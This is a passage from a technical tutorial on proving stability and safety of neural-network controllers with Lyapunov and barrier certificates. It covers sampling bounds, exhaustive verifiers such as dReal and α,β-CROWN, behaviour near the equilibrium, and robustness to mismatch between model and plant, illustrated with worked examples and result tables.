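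A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. If V satisfies its conditions along M new random trajectories, we can be 99% confident that it violates them on less than 4.6/M of all trajectories, however many parameters V has. For 10,000 trajectories, that is 0.046%.

Boffi and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to a simulated four-legged robot that recovers its stance after a random push. They trained V on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 others. Over 30 repetitions, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11%. When they instead held out a tenth of the training data for the test, the median bound was 1.99%.

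A bound on how often V fails does not show where it fails. The bound applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so the failure rate could be higher if the robot is pushed harder. The set where V works also may not be invariant, because the bound does not rule out trajectories that start in the set and leave it. The robot may still stay upright on a trajectory where V fails, but V cannot be used to prove anything about that trajectory.

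Boffi and colleagues also derive a result without probabilities. If V fails to decrease as required for only a small enough share of starting states, then it decreases at a slightly reduced rate everywhere in a slightly smaller region except a ball around the origin. The number of trajectories needed for a ball of radius ζ grows like k/ζ²ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. For ζ = 0.1, that is 10,000k trajectories in two dimensions and 10¹²k in six. They note that exponential growth in n is unavoidable without further assumptions about the plant.

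The theorem requires incremental stability, which means that trajectories that start close together stay close together. The trap at x = 0.5 violates this assumption, because trajectories that start just either side of its lower edge end up half a unit apart. The assumption is also hard to justify for a learned policy, because it includes part of what we wanted to prove. If one of the two trajectories is the equilibrium itself, the assumption implies that every trajectory that starts near the equilibrium stays near it, which is what stability means.

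### When a grid of samples becomes a proof

Samples can prove a condition everywhere if we know how fast it can change between them. Let q(x) be the quantity that must be negative, for example V'(x). Suppose q has a Lipschitz constant K, so its values at two states differ by at most K times the distance between them. If every state lies within a distance r of a sample, and q is at most −m at all samples, then

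q(x) ≤ Kr − m

at every state. The condition therefore holds everywhere if m > Kr. This argument would have exposed the trap, because x' has to change there at a rate of at least 1,000. A proven bound on the slope well below that would rule such an error out, and without one, the grid would have to be extremely fine.

The difficulty is the number of samples. Suppose an n-dimensional box with sides of length 2 is divided into equal cells, s along each side, with one sample at the centre of each cell. Then r = √n/s, so s must be greater than K√n/m. The table gives the numbers for K = 1 and m = 0.1.

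| State variables | Samples along each side | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 4 | 21 | 194,481 |
| 6 | 25 | 244 million |
| 12 | 35 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million samples per second, the six-dimensional check takes about four minutes and the twelve-dimensional one more than 100,000 years. In n dimensions, halving the margin multiplies the number of samples by about 2ⁿ. Dawson and colleagues used a spacing of 0.008 for a two-dimensional slice of the hovering quadrotor's state space. Sampling all nine variables at that spacing, over the ranges they trained on, would take about 5 × 10²⁶ samples.

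K also needs a proof. Estimating it from samples is not enough, because samples on either side of the trap suggest a slope of 1. For a neural network, multiplying bounds on how much each layer can stretch distances gives a bound on K, but this bound is often far too large. If three layers can each stretch distances by a factor of 5, the bound is 125. Using K = 125 instead of 1 would multiply the number of samples needed in four dimensions by about 244 million. Dawson and colleagues suggest using spectral normalization to limit this stretching during training, which would make such checks easier.

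The margin is a problem near the equilibrium, where V' approaches zero. For the damped spring, V' = −(x₁² + x₂²), and its largest slope in the box with sides of length 2 is about 2.8. Even if we leave out a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin, a uniform grid needs about 183,000 samples. But the slope is also small near the origin, so we can make each cell's size proportional to its distance from the origin, and a few hundred cells are then enough. Tools for exhaustive checks take this idea further by bounding a condition over a whole cell and splitting only the cells where the bound is too loose.

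## How a neural controller and its certificate are checked at every state

A computer can prove that a condition holds at infinitely many states by checking a whole region at once. It assumes that some state in the region violates the condition, then tries to show that no such state exists.

### The formula to refute

Take a fixed policy, a function V that is positive except at the origin, and a box B around the origin. The proof fails if either of these states exists:

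- a state in B other than the origin with V(x) ≤ c and V'(x) ≥ 0
- a state on the edge of B with V(x) ≤ c

If neither exists, the part of the level set inside B does not touch the edge of B, and invariance and convergence follow from the level-set theorem. To prove safety as well as stability, the computer must also show that no unsafe state in B has V(x) ≤ c.

Many verifiers accept only boxes as input regions, so the usual approach is to prove that every state in a box B satisfies V(x) > c or V'(x) < 0. Requiring V' < 0 throughout B would be simpler, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that this is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

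In discrete time, a state in B could jump out of B in one step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles this with a larger box that contains every possible next state from B. If c is below the smallest value of V in the region between the two boxes, a state in B with V < c cannot jump into that region, because V would have to rise.

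When the policy is left open, a barrier function h fails at a state with h ≥ 0 if that state is unsafe or if no allowed input gives h' + a(h) ≥ 0. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks for such states without searching over inputs. Because h' + a(h) is linear in the input u, if each input has a lower and an upper limit, the expression always reaches its maximum with every input at one of its limits. The check covers a box of states but does not require h < 0 on the box's edge, so if the set h ≥ 0 reaches that edge, one must also prove that the plant cannot leave the box there.

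### Training against counterexamples

Most researchers combine checking with training in a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis. They train on samples, search for violations, add them to the data, and repeat until an exhaustive check finds none. Mandal and colleagues used this loop for docking.

The program usually starts the search by picking many random states and moving each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. This finds most violations quickly, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist, so the loop still needs the exhaustive check at the end. The loop may also run forever, since correcting V at one state can cause a violation at another.

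A good starting point helps the loop a great deal. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate training stage before the loop, which fits V to a version of Zubov's equation. The solution of this equation approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so the current V estimates that region throughout training.

They use this estimate to choose samples. Much of the method's difficulty comes from how small the region can be compared with the box around it. For their cart-pole, the region fills less than 1% of the box, so almost all random samples from the box would fall outside the region. They draw one batch of states from inside the estimated region and another from states where V is close to 1. They need both because the region would shrink towards the origin if they used only outside samples, and would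 never grow if they used only inside ones.

At regular intervals, they also simulate trajectories from the estimated region and extend the box to contain all those that converge. For the double integrator, the box started at 1 unit in each direction and grew to 27.6 in position and 9.6 in velocity.

Policies for a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor were trained with each stage of the method alone and with both, to test whether both were needed. With only the second stage, the counterexample loop, no policy passed a test on simulated trajectories. With only the first stage, every policy passed that test, but a search found counterexamples for all of them. With both stages, the search found none, and every cart-pole policy also passed the exhaustive check.

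Some conditions can also be built into the network so that training cannot break them. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines V as a sum of squares that is zero at the equilibrium, and adds the term k log(1 + (x₁ + … + xₙ)²) to make V positive everywhere else. But this term is also zero at states such as (1, −1), where positivity still depends on the trained network. Adding a small multiple of ‖x‖² instead would make V positive everywhere except the equilibrium.

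### What dReal's tolerance means

dReal is a solver for formulas that contain nonlinear functions such as sines and exponentials. It encloses each expression in an interval, discards boxes where the formula cannot hold, and splits the remaining boxes. Exact answers are impossible in general for such formulas, so dReal works with a tolerance δ that the user chooses.

In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) require the solver to report either that the formula has no solution or that a weakened version, with each inequality relaxed by δ, has one. For example, if we search for a state with V' ≥ 0 and δ is 0.001, the weakened search accepts any state with V' ≥ −0.001.

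A "no solution" answer is exact and proves that V decreases at every state in the region. The tolerance affects only reported solutions, which may be false alarms, for example a state where V' = −0.0005. Evaluating V' at the reported state shows whether it is one. If it is, one can use a smaller δ, which usually takes longer, or retrain V so that it decreases faster. If V' is below −δ throughout the region, dReal must return "no solution".

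This changes if the solver also searches for V. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to questions of the form "are there parameters for which the condition holds at every state?", using a counterexample loop inside the solver. Here the tolerance applies to a positive answer, so the resulting V is guaranteed to meet only the weakened conditions and needs a separate check.

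*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that dReal can output a logical proof of its answer, which an independent program can check. Without that check, a mistake in the solver would invalidate the certificate unnoticed.

### Bounding a network over a box

The other kind of checker computes a guaranteed bound on the network's output over a box. If the bound proves the condition, the box is finished. If not, the checker splits the box and tries again on each part.

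A small example shows how this works. Let the plant be x⁺ = x + u. The policy pushes back with 1.5 times the state, but never with more than 1.5. For positive x, a network with one hidden neuron can compute this as

u = −1.5x + 1.5r, with r = ReLU(x − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let V = |x|. We want to prove that V(x) − V(x⁺) is positive at every state from 0.5 to 2.

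The neuron's input, x − 1, runs from −0.5 to 1. On this range, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so

0 ≤ r ≤ ⅔(x − 0.5)

The next state is x⁺ = −0.5x + 1.5r, which gives

−0.5x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.5x − 0.5

and x⁺ therefore lies between −1 and 0.5. On that range, |x⁺| also lies below the line through its endpoints, which is (2 − x⁺)/3. Since x⁺ is at least −0.5x, this is at most ⅔ + x/6. Hence

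V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ⅚x − ⅔

At x = 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.25, so the bound is too loose to show whether V rises there.

We now split the interval at 1.25. In the upper half the neuron is always on, so r = x − 1 and x⁺ = x − 1.5. Repeating the calculation gives V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ⅔x + ⅙, which is at least 1. In the lower half the line above the ReLU is less steep, and r ≤ ⅓(x − 0.5). This gives x⁺ ≤ −0.25. Since x⁺ is negative, |x⁺| = 0.5x − 1.5r ≤ 0.5x, and so V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ 0.5x ≥ 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so one split is enough to complete the proof.

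Interval arithmetic would keep only the range of each quantity, not how it depends on x. It gives a bound of −0.75 for the whole interval and −0.125 for the lower half, so it would need further splits. Linear bounds are tighter because the x in V(x) partly cancels the x in V(x⁺).

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same idea to large networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear step with two linear bounds, until the bounds depend only on the input. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. For a ReLU whose input z can be positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the verifier can adjust α to tighten the result. It usually splits a box along the side where the length times the slope of the bound is largest. It returns "verified", "falsified" with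 a violating state, or "unknown" if time runs out.

Instead of splitting the input, a verifier can treat the cases "neuron on" and "neuron off" separately, which removes the error from that neuron. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this method.

### The gradient of V in continuous time

In continuous time the condition contains V' = ∇V·(f + gπ), so the verifier has to bound the gradient of the network as well as its output. The chain rule expresses this gradient as a product of one matrix per layer, and linear bounds handle products badly. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which gives the linear bound

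pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀

The error of this bound can be as large as the width of p's range times the width of q's range. Halving both widths cuts this maximum error to a quarter, but halving every side of a box splits it into 4 boxes in two dimensions and 64 in six.

Vertovec and colleagues use such bounds for the gradient of h and its product with the plant's equations. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split any piece along its longest edge if its bounds are inconclusive. Most splits occur where h or the barrier condition is close to zero.

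*Hyperlyve* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using a V made of flat pieces. The gradient is constant on each piece, so only the plant's motion needs bounds. But V has kinks, so the method must use one-sided derivatives. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the condition using its value and slope at one state and a limit on its second derivatives. This method resembles the grid proofs of the previous section, but its error shrinks with the square of the cell size.

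### Why the neighbourhood of the equilibrium is difficult

V' approaches zero near the equilibrium, so the margin a checker needs disappears there, as it does with a grid of samples. For the damped spring, where V' = −‖x‖², a tolerance of δ = 0.001 lets every state within 0.032 of the origin satisfy the weakened formula, so dReal can report a violation there even though V is valid.

Bound propagation has the same difficulty. In the example with V = |x|, the next state near the origin is x⁺ = −0.5x. Over the interval from −ε to ε, the best linear lower bound on V(x) − V(x⁺) is −ε/2. Shrinking the interval brings this bound closer to zero but never makes it positive.

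A common response is to leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of the check. *LLM2Cert* (2026) lists an earlier dReal proof for a pendulum that covered only states between 0.4 and 4 units from the origin. Lu and colleagues object that, with this region left out, a controller can pass the check even if it does not stabilise the plant at all.

Li and colleagues found that this objection applies to a previously published policy for the double integrator. The origin is an equilibrium only if the input there is zero, but the policy applied 0.3733. No check limited to states outside a ball around the origin could have revealed this. Their own policy subtracts the network's output at the target from its output at x, then adds the input that holds the plant at the target. This makes the target an equilibrium for any network weights.

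They also replace the ball with a level set of V. If V decreases at every state with c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and the plant cannot leave through the edge of the box, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The unproved set makes up only 0.003% of the certified region for the cart-pole and at most 0.08% for the plants with two state variables, but the plant could still circle inside it forever, as in a goal region.

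A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. An example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues checks V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶ instead of a strict decrease. If the trajectory stays in the checked region, this proves that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero.

### Closing the gap with a linearized analysis

Near the equilibrium, we can write a smooth closed loop as x' = Ax + e(x), where A is the linearization and the error satisfies ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖². If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, a standard matrix equation gives a quadratic function U = xᵀPx for which the linear part contributes exactly −‖x‖² to U'. The error adds at most 2L‖P‖‖x‖³. Together,

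U' ≤ −‖x‖²(1 − 2L‖P‖‖x‖)

which is negative at every state other than the origin within a distance of 1/(2L‖P‖). The argument works because it compares U' with ‖x‖² instead of with a fixed margin. To find L, one needs a proven bound on the second derivatives of the closed loop, including the policy. Smooth activation functions such as tanh allow this. A ReLU network has no linearization at the origin if one of its kinks there affects the output.

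*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses this method for a magnet that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. dReal proved the conditions everywhere outside a small ball of states. Inside it, the largest real part of any eigenvalue was −7.48, and bounds on the second derivatives guaranteed convergence up to a radius of 0.0617, which is larger than the radius of the region that dReal skipped.

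If V and U are different functions, it is also necessary to check that the set V ≤ c₁ lies inside a level set of U on which U decreases. Otherwise, a trajectory could finish the part covered by V at a state that U does not cover.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) uses one function both near the equilibrium and farther away. Liu multiplies a local Lyapunov function V₀ by e^G, where G is a network shifted so that G(0) = 0. The product V is positive away from the origin for any weights and behaves like V₀ near it. Liu checks the relative rate V'/V because it stays below a negative number near the equilibrium instead of approaching zero. He proves that this rate is negative in a small ball by bounding G's slope, and in the rest of the level set by using dReal or α,β-CROWN.

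His method also covers plants whose stability can't be determined from the linearization. In one example, the plant's equations start with cubic terms, so A = 0, and dividing V'/V by ‖x‖² restores the margin. Rounding errors matter most where margins are small, so the constants for the inner ball are computed with exact fractions and arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction.

### What the checks can handle now

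The table shows what recent exhaustive checks of continuous-time plants have proved.

| Work and plant | State variables | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six tasks with four plants | 2 | Stability, up to the small set V ≤ c₁ | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, cart-pole | 4 | Stability, up to the small set V ≤ c₁ | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues, planar quadrotor | 6 | Invariance of one level set | 58 hours |
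| Liu, two plants without a learned policy | 2 | Stability | 20 and 53 seconds |
| Vertovec and colleagues, cart-pole | 4 | Safety under a suitable input | At most 36 minutes |

All these times are for bound propagation. On the six tasks with two state variables, dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours, 30 to 10,000 times slower than bound propagation. It returned no answer for the cart-pole. For Liu's two plants, dReal took 1,045 and 346 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, so it is not always that much slower.

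Li and colleagues' method is fast partly because of how it chooses c₁ and c₂. Earlier work repeated the whole check for many trial values. Li and colleagues' program starts with a wide band between c₁ and c₂ and narrows it whenever it finds a violating state near one end. Boxes that have already passed do not need to be checked again, because the new band lies inside the old one.

For the planar quadrotor, they could check only a thin band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001. This proves that the plant cannot leave the set V ≤ 0.2, but not that it converges. They also trained a policy for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, where even the fast search kept finding violations. More than a million simulated trajectories still all converged. By the test-set bound from the previous section, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.0005% of starting states drawn the same way fail.

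Liu likewise tests only sampled states for a plant with ten state variables. About half of roughly a million random states fell inside the level set, and V decreased at all of those. He calls this numerical evidence and notes that a proof remains challenging for both kinds of checker.

The certified regions have grown considerably. For the cart-pole, Li and colleagues report a volume of 306, and all five training runs succeeded. Certified training, a 2024 method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, trains on bounds over boxes, splitting them as needed, to make the network easier to verify. It reached a volume of 0.93 in one run out of five. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the volumes were 1,169 for Li and colleagues and 306 for certified training. The comparison is not quite even, because the older method certifies discrete-time models and trains in a fixed box. Li and colleagues report their largest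 improvement, a factor of about 150,000, for the planar quadrotor, but the larger region there has passed only the search for counterexamples.

Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks using a graphics card with only 6 gigabytes of memory. Bound propagation took 145 seconds to verify a barrier function with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, while dReal ran out of time. On two smaller networks, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, and bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8. Their result covers only safety, and a learned policy still has to choose a safe input, for example through a safety filter.

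Discrete-time checks can handle systems with more state variables because they don't require the gradient of V. For example, Long and colleagues certified a quadrotor with six state variables, though the guarantee holds only at the sampling instants.

A stability result such as the one for the cart-pole can be extended to prove safety as well by choosing a level of V between c₁ and c₂ whose sublevel set contains no unsafe state. Checking this requires bounds on V but not on its gradient. If the track is short, much of the large certified region would be lost, because Li and colleagues trained V without any safety limits on the state.

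Other methods include the safe bounds from the start, as Meng and Liu did for their Lyapunov-barrier functions. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the regions from which a discrete-time system converges safely, in a form that a verifier can certify.

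## Whether the proof survives a difference between model and plant

An exhaustive check proves that V decreases under the model's equations, but the real plant never follows those equations exactly. The model may have a wrong parameter, such as a mass that is too low, or leave out forces such as wind. The sensors may report a slightly wrong state. A digital controller updates the control input only at intervals, while a continuous-time proof assumes continuous updates.

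No certificate covers every difference between model and plant. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robustness always refers to a specified family of plants and disturbances. One therefore has to work out how large a difference a given certificate tolerates.

### A disturbance on the double integrator

Take the double integrator under the policy u = −x₁ − x₂ again and add an unknown disturbance d to the force. The disturbance may change over time, but its size never exceeds D. With the same V as before,

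V' = −(x₁² + x₂²) + (x₁ + 2x₂)d

Since |x₁ + 2x₂| is at most √5‖x‖, V still decreases wherever ‖x‖ is greater than √5 D, or about 2.24D.

The largest level set that fits in the box was V ≤ 5/6, and its edge comes no closer to the origin than 0.68. If D is at most 0.30, V therefore decreases everywhere on the edge, and the level set stays invariant. (A separate calculation for each state on the edge raises the limit slightly, to 0.32.)

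The mismatch weakens convergence more. The plant's state now approaches the smallest level set that contains the disc of radius 2.24D, and V gives no information about its behavior inside that set. The set covers 11% of the certified region for D = 0.1, 43% for D = 0.2 and 98% for D = 0.3.

Under a constant push of 0.1, the mass comes to rest at x₁ = 0.1, so the origin is no longer an equilibrium and no other V could prove convergence to it. But a better V could give a smaller inner set. For D = 0.1, the inner set includes positions up to 0.27, while even the worst disturbance of that size cannot keep the mass more than 0.14 from x₁ = 0.

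The safety proof survives a small difference between model and plant because it only requires V to decrease on the edge of the level set. The edge is compact and does not contain the origin, so V' stays below some fixed negative number there and remains negative under a small enough disturbance. Convergence requires V to decrease arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, where V' approaches zero, so a small disturbance weakens the guarantee to convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, much like a goal region.

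*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) computes a similar limit for learned models in which a neural network represents the system's energy. An isolated minimum of the energy has a compact level set around it, and the paper gives a formula for an input size up to which this set stays invariant.

### Wrong parameters and wrong readings

Some errors leave the equilibrium in place, and then exact convergence can survive too. Suppose the mass is m instead of 1, so that x₂' = −(x₁ + x₂)/m. With k = 1/m,

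V' = −kx₁² + 3(1 − k)x₁x₂ − (2k − 1)x₂²

This is negative away from the origin for every mass between 0.08 and 1.48. The same V and level set therefore prove safety and convergence even if the mass is 48% greater than the model assumes. The plant converges for any positive mass, so the upper limit comes from the choice of V.

V' is linear in k, so checking the lightest and heaviest masses covers every mass in between. Dawson and colleagues train on several versions of each plant, and the same argument could turn this into a proof if the parameters enter the equations linearly and an exhaustive check covers the extreme versions.

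Sensor errors act like a disturbance. If the readings are wrong by e₁ and e₂, the policy applies −x₁ − x₂ − e₁ − e₂, so d = −(e₁ + e₂). The level set stays invariant if neither reading is wrong by more than 0.15. For a neural policy, the error in the control input is at most the policy's Lipschitz constant times the sensor error, so a policy that reacts sharply to small changes tolerates less error.

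### A policy that acts at intervals

Now suppose the controller reads the state every T time units and holds the force constant in between. For this linear plant, we can calculate the motion between readings exactly. After each reading, V stays below its value at that reading for about 1.23 time units. The level set therefore stays invariant for any T up to 1.2, including between readings. The plant still converges to the origin because V is lower at each new reading. If T is 2 or more, the plant no longer converges.

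Nonlinear plants rarely allow such a calculation. A more general method treats the gap between the held input and the policy's current output as a disturbance. In the level set above, neither the speed nor the held force exceeds 1, so the policy's output changes at a rate of at most 2, and the gap stays within 0.30 if T is at most 0.15. This proof is valid, but it requires readings eight times as often as necessary.

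A discrete-time certificate has the opposite problem, since it covers only the sampling instants. If the plant's speed is at most M and samples are taken every T seconds, the state is never more than MT/2 from the nearest sample. Proving that every sampled state lies at least MT/2 inside the safe bounds therefore shows that the plant is also safe between samples. In the docking task below, a step lasts one second and the spacecraft may move at up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis. The required margin is therefore about 0.25 metres, and the safe square extends 2 metres from the target.

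### Building the margin into the certificate

Wang and colleagues extend the discrete-time reach-while-avoid certificate to plants that do not land exactly where the model predicts. Their condition requires

V(y) ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state y within a distance δ of the predicted next state. As before, it applies outside the goal region wherever V(x) ≤ β. The original proof then works without change, because V still falls by at least ε at each step, wherever in that neighbourhood the plant lands.

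An ordinary certificate already has some of this robustness. Suppose V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by at least ε₀ at each step of the model. If the plant's next state is within δ of the model's prediction, V is at most Lδ higher than predicted, so it still falls by at least ε₀ − Lδ. The certificate still holds for any δ below ε₀/L. Multiplying V by a constant does not raise this bound, because it scales ε₀ and L by the same factor. To raise it, training has to increase ε₀ relative to L.

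Wang and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Adversarial training searches near each predicted next state for the point where V is highest and trains V to be low enough there, but the search may miss the worst point. The neighbourhood method requires V to fall by an extra Lδ at every sampled state. The third method adds a penalty if the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper bound on L, exceeds a chosen limit. Wang and colleagues look for the smallest limit with which training still succeeds. For docking, training succeeded with a limit of 1 but did not converge within 12 hours with a limit of 0.8.

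They then use the verifier Marabou to find the largest δ for which the robust conditions hold at every state. The table gives their main results and the means of five further runs.

| Training method | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, main result | Docking, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
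| Neighbourhood | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Limit on L | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

Wang and colleagues describe the largest gain, from 0.0015 to 0.0084 for the pendulum, as 4.6 times. It is an increase of 460%, so the new bound is 5.6 times the old one. The baseline in that comparison was unusually low, though, and the best method roughly doubles the mean bound in both tasks.

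The bounds apply to each state variable at every step. For docking, the bound of 0.0172 allows an error of 1.7 centimetres in position and 1.7 centimetres per second in velocity every second. This velocity error is about a fifth of the velocity change that full thrust produces in the same time. For the pendulum, the bound of 0.0084 is about 4% of the angular velocity that gravity adds in one step at a tilt of 0.3 radians.

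The direct check matters because the formula ε₀/L gives a much smaller bound. For the pendulum, with the layers' norms limited to 3, that bound is about 0.0012, a seventh of the one Marabou proved. The formula also fails at the edges of the goal and unsafe sets, where filtering makes V jump.

Wang and colleagues also simulated an adversary that picks the perturbation that raises V the most at each step. With pendulum perturbations of up to 0.008, the ordinary controllers reached the goal safely in 41% of runs, while those trained adversarially or with a limit on L did so in every run. With docking perturbations of up to 0.03, the ordinary controllers again succeeded in 41% of runs, the adversarially trained ones in 51%, and those from both methods that use L in 100%. When docking perturbations could reach 0.05, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training, succeeding in 17% of runs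 against 34%.

Random perturbations of up to 0.05 caused no failures, even for the ordinary controllers. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, whereas a steady wind or a wrong mass in the model can keep causing errors in the same direction. Tests with random noise can therefore make a controller look more robust than it is.

Wang and colleagues leave errors in the dynamics, the observations and the controller's output to future work. But in discrete time, each of these errors just moves the next state away from the prediction, so the existing certificate covers them too if one can prove that they never move the next state by more than δ.

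### What a cautious error bound costs

Whoever doubts the model can always assume a larger error. A large enough bound restores the proof, but the certified region shrinks. A plant with one state variable shows by how much:

x' = −x + x³ + d

Without a disturbance, every state with |x| < 1 converges to the origin. With a disturbance of size up to D, V = x² decreases wherever |x| − |x|³ is greater than D. This condition fails near the origin and near |x| = 1, where the undisturbed state moves towards the origin slowly.

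| Bound D on the disturbance | Largest certified interval | Interval that the plant approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | up to 0.97 | up to 0.05 |
| 0.2 | up to 0.88 | up to 0.21 |
| 0.3 | up to 0.79 | up to 0.34 |

The two intervals meet at 0.58 when D reaches about 0.385, and for larger D the proof covers nothing. If the true disturbance never exceeds 0.05 but the best provable bound is 0.3, using 0.3 shrinks the certified interval by about a fifth and makes the region that the plant approaches almost seven times as wide.

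For a given error bound, a certificate need not exclude any state that is safe under every error within that bound. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a system is safe under every disturbance in a specified set exactly when a robust barrier function exists. The theorem allows any function, though, so a small neural network may not be able to represent it. Certifying more states for the same plant and policy requires a smaller error bound, which in turn requires data from the plant.

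### Learning the error while staying safe

Earlier work used learned models to certify fixed policies. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) combine a Lyapunov proof with a model that improves as the policy learns. They split the plant into a known part and an unknown error, and learn the error with a Gaussian process. For each state and input, the resulting model gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near existing data and large elsewhere.

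They assume that the true next state is always within βσ of μ, for all states and inputs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here δ is a probability, not a distance.) If V has a Lipschitz constant K, its value at the next state is then at most V(μ) + Kβσ. They check a grid of states and require

V(μ) + Kβσ < V(x) − Lτ

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L is an upper bound on how fast the change in V can vary between grid points. If the condition holds at every grid point in a level set, the whole level set is in the region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

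The same bound shows which experiments are safe. An experiment applies an input at a state in the level set V ≤ c. It is safe if the upper bound on V at the next state is at most c, because the next state is then also in the level set, and the current policy can bring the plant to the origin from there. The algorithm picks the safe experiment with the most uncertain outcome. The new measurement reduces σ, so the condition may hold at more states and the certified level set can grow. The algorithm also updates the policy as it learns.

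Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment ever takes the plant out of the region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm also explores at least as far as one that knows the outcomes within the safe set to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires several assumptions:

- The plant is deterministic, and the sensors measure its full state with limited noise.
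- The Lipschitz constants are known.
- The unknown error is smooth in a precise sense, with a known bound on a norm that measures how strongly it varies.
- A suitable V is available, and an initial policy already stabilises the plant near the origin.
- The plant can reach any state in the level set where the algorithm wants to take a measurement.

The smoothness bound is the hardest assumption to justify, because it limits what the plant may do where no one has measured it. The assumption about the initial policy also matters throughout learning. The grid condition, like other checks that need a margin, fails very close to the origin no matter how much data one collects, so each new policy needs a separate proof there.

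The experiment used a simulated pendulum that falls if it tilts too far, because its torque is limited. The known part of the model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay within the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. With β fixed at 2, the bound holds with high probability for each state individually, but not for all states simultaneously, so the theorem's guarantee for the whole region does not apply to the experiment.

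### Adapting the bound in flight

The more recent *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier filter with a neural network that learns the model error, and updates the error bound while the controller runs. The filter computes inputs 100 times a second and allows for any error within a certain distance of the network's estimate. This distance is set by conformal prediction, based on how wrong the network was on recent data. For a 60% confidence level, it is roughly the distance that 60% of recent errors stayed below, with more weight on the latest ones.

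In simulation, a robot was given a circular path inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to keep the robot out. The table gives results for a disturbance that alternately pulled the robot towards the obstacle's centre and pushed it away. A smaller average distance from the obstacle means less unnecessary caution.

| Controller | Average distance from obstacle (metres) | Share of time in violation |
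|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no disturbance | 0.04 | 0% |
| Robust filter, worst-case bound | 1.59 | 0% |
| Adaptive filter with a fixed form of error, tuned | 0.28 | 42.5% |
| Network trained in flight, approximate bound | 0.36 | 0% |
| Network trained in advance, approximate bound | 0.16 | 0% |
| Network trained in flight, bound from their theorem | 2.62 | 0% |

The approximate bound estimates the true error from the difference between successive states. Pan and colleagues also derive a bound that does not need this estimate, but it makes the robot even more cautious than the worst-case filter does. Its proof is also incomplete because it leaves out that the known part of the model, too, drives the predicted and actual states apart once they differ.

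The guarantee also doesn't fully explain the absence of violations. With the approximate bound and training in flight, the true error was within the predicted range only 64% of the time. The confidence level also applies to each prediction, not to a whole run with thousands of them.

They also flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a wind of 7.6 metres per second from three fans. It had to follow a figure-eight while staying at least 1 metre horizontally from the centres of two obstacles, and the reference path passed closer than that to both. For these flights they raised the confidence level to 90%. They report that the quadrotor kept a safe distance with their controller. The worst-case filter was overly cautious, and the adaptive filter, which assumes a fixed form of error, violated the limit when the wind's effect changed sharply. The controller has no Lyapunov function, so these flights test safety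 but not convergence.

### Monitoring and repair during operation

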